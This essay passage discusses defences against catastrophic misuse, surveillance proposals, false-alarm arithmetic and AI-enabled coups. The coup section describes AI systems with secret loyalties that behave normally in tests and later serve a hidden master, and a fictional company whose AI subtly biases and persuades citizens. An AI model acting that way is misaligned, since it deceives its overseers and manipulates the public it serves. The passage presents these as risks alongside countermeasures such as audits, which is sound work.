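Better defences protect people without anyone having to find out who is dangerous. They work equally well against a fanatic, a careless laboratory and a natural epidemic.

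How destructive a technology is depends on what else exists. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much easier to live with once a society has fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He would like faster work on detecting outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, and none on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine can prevent more deaths if it is ready before the germ is made.

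A partial defence can end an epidemic if it brings the average number of people each case infects below one. Suppose each person who catches a new germ infects three others. If cleaner indoor air, masks and quick testing prevent 60 per cent of infections, each case still causes 1.2 more, and the outbreak grows until it reaches much of the world. If they prevent 70 per cent, each case causes only 0.9 more, and an attack that infects 100 people remains a local disaster, dying out after about 1,000 cases. For a germ that spreads from each person to ten others, the measures would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections.

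In software, defenders have some advantages. They can use AI to find flaws in their own code before they release it, and one fix can protect every copy of a program. They can also keep backups, so that a successful attack loses them days of work rather than destroying the data for good. But AI can find flaws in other people's code too, so a company that gives a model to defenders has to trust that none of them will use it to attack.

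When people can recover from an attack, it makes sense to compare safeguards by average losses. Halving the number of attacks, the share that succeed or the damage from each success halves the total loss. When people can't recover, it makes sense to compare the chance that any attack ever succeeds. If a defence leaves a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year, the chance over 50 years is about 40 per cent. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent reduces this to about 5 per cent.

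Defence alone would be enough only if it had the advantage against every weapon a small group could ever make, which seems unlikely. Bostrom warns that some destructive technologies may keep their advantage over defences however far both develop, and thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear explosions. With engineered diseases, either attack or defence could gain the advantage, since both germs and vaccines can improve.

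Defence mostly costs money, but those who pay for it often aren't the ones who benefit. A landlord who installs better ventilation protects everyone his tenants would have infected, but only his tenants pay him rent. Nielsen argues that this is why markets supply too little safety. One possible remedy is to tax technologies for the harm they do to others, and he wonders about an "AI danger tax" that would work somewhat like a carbon tax. The rate would be hard to set, because most of the harm he worries about has not happened yet.

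### Watching for attackers

If a weapon is easy to make, its materials are everywhere and no defence exists, an attacker can be stopped only while preparing. Bostrom calls this *preventive policing*. States would have to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction. Their success would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things that people should be free to do.

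Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive monitoring might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and hides faces until an investigation needs them, and other people and machines monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output if the price fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, or about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for 8 billion people. He thinks it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

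The system would need to exist before anyone knew it was necessary, because a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody can use it to kill millions. Setting up the cameras, software and police units would take years, so Bostrom considers doing it early and leaving most of the system's powers unused. Every country would also have to take part. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would become a refuge for attackers.

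Bostrom accepts that all this could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority enforce its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A system on standby would also tempt whoever came to power next. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh these harms.

In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises Bostrom for looking for new advantages of stronger government without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. Hanson cites the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. He argues that if an extreme, unlikely disaster counts as a reason for more control, an extreme, unlikely tyranny should count as a reason for less, and that the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He also thinks governments handle extreme scenarios particularly badly, and gives their response to fears about nanotechnology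 as an example. He would rather make institutions govern better, so that people could have more of the benefits without the harms.

Hanson also doubts the common warning that guns, germs, planes and hacking let small groups do ever more damage. He had never seen data showing such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for one in 2018 and found no strong trend. Sandberg noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

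Hanson's objection is a good reason to distrust vague claims that the world is getting more dangerous, but it is less reassuring about AI. If the damage attackers did stayed level because powerful weapons took many people to operate, the trend could change once machines do those people's work. The objection also predates the AI models that might do that work.

Nielsen takes surveillance seriously but, with the Stasi and the KGB in mind, is extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's version, and he suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether people could design *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would detect catastrophic plans while leaving everyone at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, since nobody can prove mathematically how police will behave. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the American intelligence agency NSA seem to have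 done so little harm to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German.

Nielsen finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems were so badly designed. They had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, and faced no effective competition, so there should be obvious ways to do better. For example, an agency could store encrypted recordings, a court could hold the key, and a third body could publish how often the court uses it.

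But Nielsen also says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes competition a doubtful remedy. Apple's customers can buy another phone, and Apple can't arrest them, but people under a worldwide surveillance system that nobody may leave would have neither protection.

### What a false alarm costs

Even an excellent test for dangerous people would mostly flag harmless ones. If ten people in a population of a million are planning an attack, a test that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 10 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. A flagged person would have about a one in a thousand chance of being an attacker.

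If the same test were given to everyone in the world, and one person in a million were an attacker, it would flag 80 million innocent people and still miss 80 of the 8,000 attackers. If an attack were irreversible, missing 80 attackers might be as bad as having no test.

Bostrom imagines governments jailing people whenever unreliable signs suggest a more than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the test above would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The authorities would then jail a thousand innocent people to catch ten attackers.

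A second test can help. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people would fail both, along with nearly all the attackers. But the mistakes of real tests are seldom independent. A chemistry student who reads about explosives may be flagged by an algorithm that checks his searches, another that checks his purchases, and a police officer who looks at both.

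A more reliable improvement is to test only people who have taken an unusual step that an attack requires. Suppose 1,000 of the million people order custom-made DNA, including all ten attackers. If the authorities apply the original test only to these customers, they get about ten true alarms and ten false ones. Controls on materials therefore make attacks harder and monitoring more accurate, and the authorities don't have to test the other 999,000 people.

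How accurate a test has to be depends on what happens to the people it flags. An AI that wrongly refuses to answer 10,000 harmless questions about viruses annoys the people who asked and slows some useful research, whereas police who wrongly arrest 10,000 people ruin many lives and probably create new enemies. So it can be reasonable for a model to refuse a request that one sender in a million would misuse, but nobody should go to prison because of a one-in-a-million chance that they are dangerous.

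### When the trusted few are the danger

Restricted access and surveillance can protect people from a fanatical minority, but both require trusting another small group. The staff of a few AI companies and government agencies keep the abilities that everyone else has to give up. If those staff have or acquire extreme values, the safeguards help them.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. As Althaus and co-authors summarise it, the dangers include small groups with exclusive access to abilities that make a coup possible, and AI systems with *secret loyalties* to particular people.

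Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a small group with enough AI workers might seize a government without help from other people. In the past, large projects have needed many willing helpers, and the Manhattan Project had 130,000 at its peak.

She describes three ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI for a coup:

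- Designers could openly build the systems to obey a head of state or an official instead of the law.
- Someone at the company that makes them could hide a loyalty in them. They would behave normally in tests and act for their real master later, and might pass the loyalty on to the AI systems they helped to build.
- A company or country with much better hacking tools could break into many systems at once, and either use them or switch them off.

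A plotter might not need to control the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded the other troops not to intervene. Coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, but that record dates from when plotters needed soldiers, who could refuse to take part.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because citizens work, pay taxes and can rebel. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, a company called Apex supplies the AI systems that advise both the government and the public. The systems subtly favour Apex, and nobody outside the company has a model good enough to detect the bias. When citizens ask their AI about a merger that would strengthen Apex, it argues persuasively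 that the merger is good for the country.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and publish rules under which their models refuse to help with a coup, even when a company executive or government official asks. They also recommend that outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, which published rules won't reveal. They further recommend better computer security, to make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model or steal it, and sharing access to the capabilities among more people.

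Hadshar thinks that audits and internal security are fairly tractable because almost everyone has an interest in them, including most people in power, who might otherwise lose out to a rival. She is less hopeful about the economic forces that concentrate power, and she warns that people in authority may remove a safeguard as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Audits therefore can't protect people from a company that is able to dismiss its auditor.

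Whether to share access more widely or restrict it depends on whether the people with access can stop each other. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the leaders of an organisation with powerful AI would try to seize the state. If five equally strong organisations have it and at least three would have to conspire, the yearly risk falls from 2 per cent with a single organisation to below 1 in 10,000, provided their decisions are independent. But suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody in any one organisation would release a deadly germ. No other organisation can undo that, so going from one organisation to five raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

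It therefore makes sense to restrict some abilities much more tightly than others. Knowing how to make a plague hardly helps citizens resist a tyrant, so withholding that knowledge takes little power from them. Withholding the best legal, economic and investigative AI would take away a lot, because they need it to notice what the people in charge are doing. It is harder to decide how tightly to restrict hacking tools, since the same ability helps a criminal rob a hospital and an independent auditor find a hidden loyalty.

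The people who control the restricted abilities also need to be accountable to others. Althaus and co-authors attribute less than 3 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies. That figure makes democracies look a little safer than they were, because there were few of them for much of that period. Still, it suggests that elections, courts and a free press protect people better than the good character of whoever is in charge.

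Nielsen is uneasy about power gradually shifting to the people who understand and build technology, because nearly every proposal for dealing with dangerous technology, including his own, involves more technology. AI could help everyone else by letting them say what they want in ordinary words. But he suspects that saying it well also takes expertise, and that the gap between experts and everyone else will grow.

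### Who decides which values are too extreme?

A government that wants to stop fanatics can forbid certain acts or act against people with certain beliefs. Few believers become attackers, so targeting beliefs would punish many people who would never attack, though it might stop some attackers early. By the rough comparison made earlier, locking up every radical Islamist would mean imprisoning about 10,000 people for each one who joined ISIS. It would also give the others a grievance. Althaus and co-authors warn against treating fanatics as irredeemable, since many can reform.

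The American abolitionists are a useful test of any rule against dangerous beliefs, because their opponents called them fanatics and hardly anyone now thinks slavery was right. Such a rule would have silenced them, since slaveholders sincerely regarded abolitionism as a threat to public order and, in much of the country, would have decided which beliefs to forbid.

Althaus and co-authors suggest that *law-following AI*, which refuses to do anything illegal, might help to prevent coups, since a coup is illegal by definition. But once a coup has succeeded, its leaders write the laws. A rule against breaking the law would also have failed in the same way as the absolute respect for property imagined earlier, because the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help a slave escape.

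Surveillance would have hurt the abolitionists even more. People hid runaways in barns and cellars and moved them at night, which they could not have done with cameras around their necks. Bostrom worries that people with unpopular beliefs would no longer find refuge in anonymity, and that is almost exactly the protection the abolitionists would have lost.

A rule against particular harms gives a different result because it applies regardless of how unusual anyone's beliefs are. Althaus and co-authors propose that the most important law for a world with very advanced AI might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. In 1850, slaveholders who whipped enslaved people would have broken that law. John Brown might also have broken it with his later killings, but the abolitionists who wrote pamphlets and hid runaways would not have.

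A rule against causing extreme suffering has gaps, however. Killing everyone with a painless poison would not violate it, so a separate rule against mass killing would be necessary. Because it protects all sentient beings, it could also forbid much of modern farming. Most people eat meat, so the rule might apply to the majority and not to the extremists they had in mind. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as extreme suffering and who can feel it.

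Requiring overwhelming agreement is one way to limit the discretion of whoever decides which acts to police. The policing Bostrom has in mind would target acts that more than 99 per cent of people very strongly oppose. This would protect any minority larger than 1 per cent, and so be a much stronger safeguard than a majority vote. Taken literally, though, the threshold would prevent the policing of even political murder, because 1.7 per cent of Americans supported murdering political opponents in the survey by Holliday and colleagues described earlier. A 95 per cent threshold would cover political murder, but it would leave minorities smaller than 5 per cent unprotected.

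Rules against acts may also apply too late, since punishing someone who has already released a plague does not stop it. The rules therefore have to cover preparations too, such as growing a dangerous germ without a licence. But the earlier the forbidden step, the more it resembles ordinary life. Collecting equipment for a weapon is a fairly clear sign of intent, but reading about germs is not, and forbidding it would come close to policing thought.

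Developers face the same choice when they train AI. They could remove fanatical books from a model's training data so that it never learns the ideas. Althaus and co-authors advise against this because they doubt that it works and fear that developers would soon start to remove whatever they disagreed with. A model trained without *Mein Kampf* would also be worse at explaining what is wrong with it. Althaus and co-authors would rather developers keep such books in the training data and give models values that lead them to reject the ideas.

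Rules against acts are weakest against a movement that gains power legally. Its members can hold meetings, publish programmes and win elections without doing anything forbidden. This is a version of the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everyone also tolerates those who mean to abolish tolerance. A government could ban such a party early, but a ruling party could use the same power against its honest rivals. Or it could let the party compete but limit the powers of the office, so that whoever wins cannot cancel the next election, dismiss the judges or order the army's machines to fire on a crowd.
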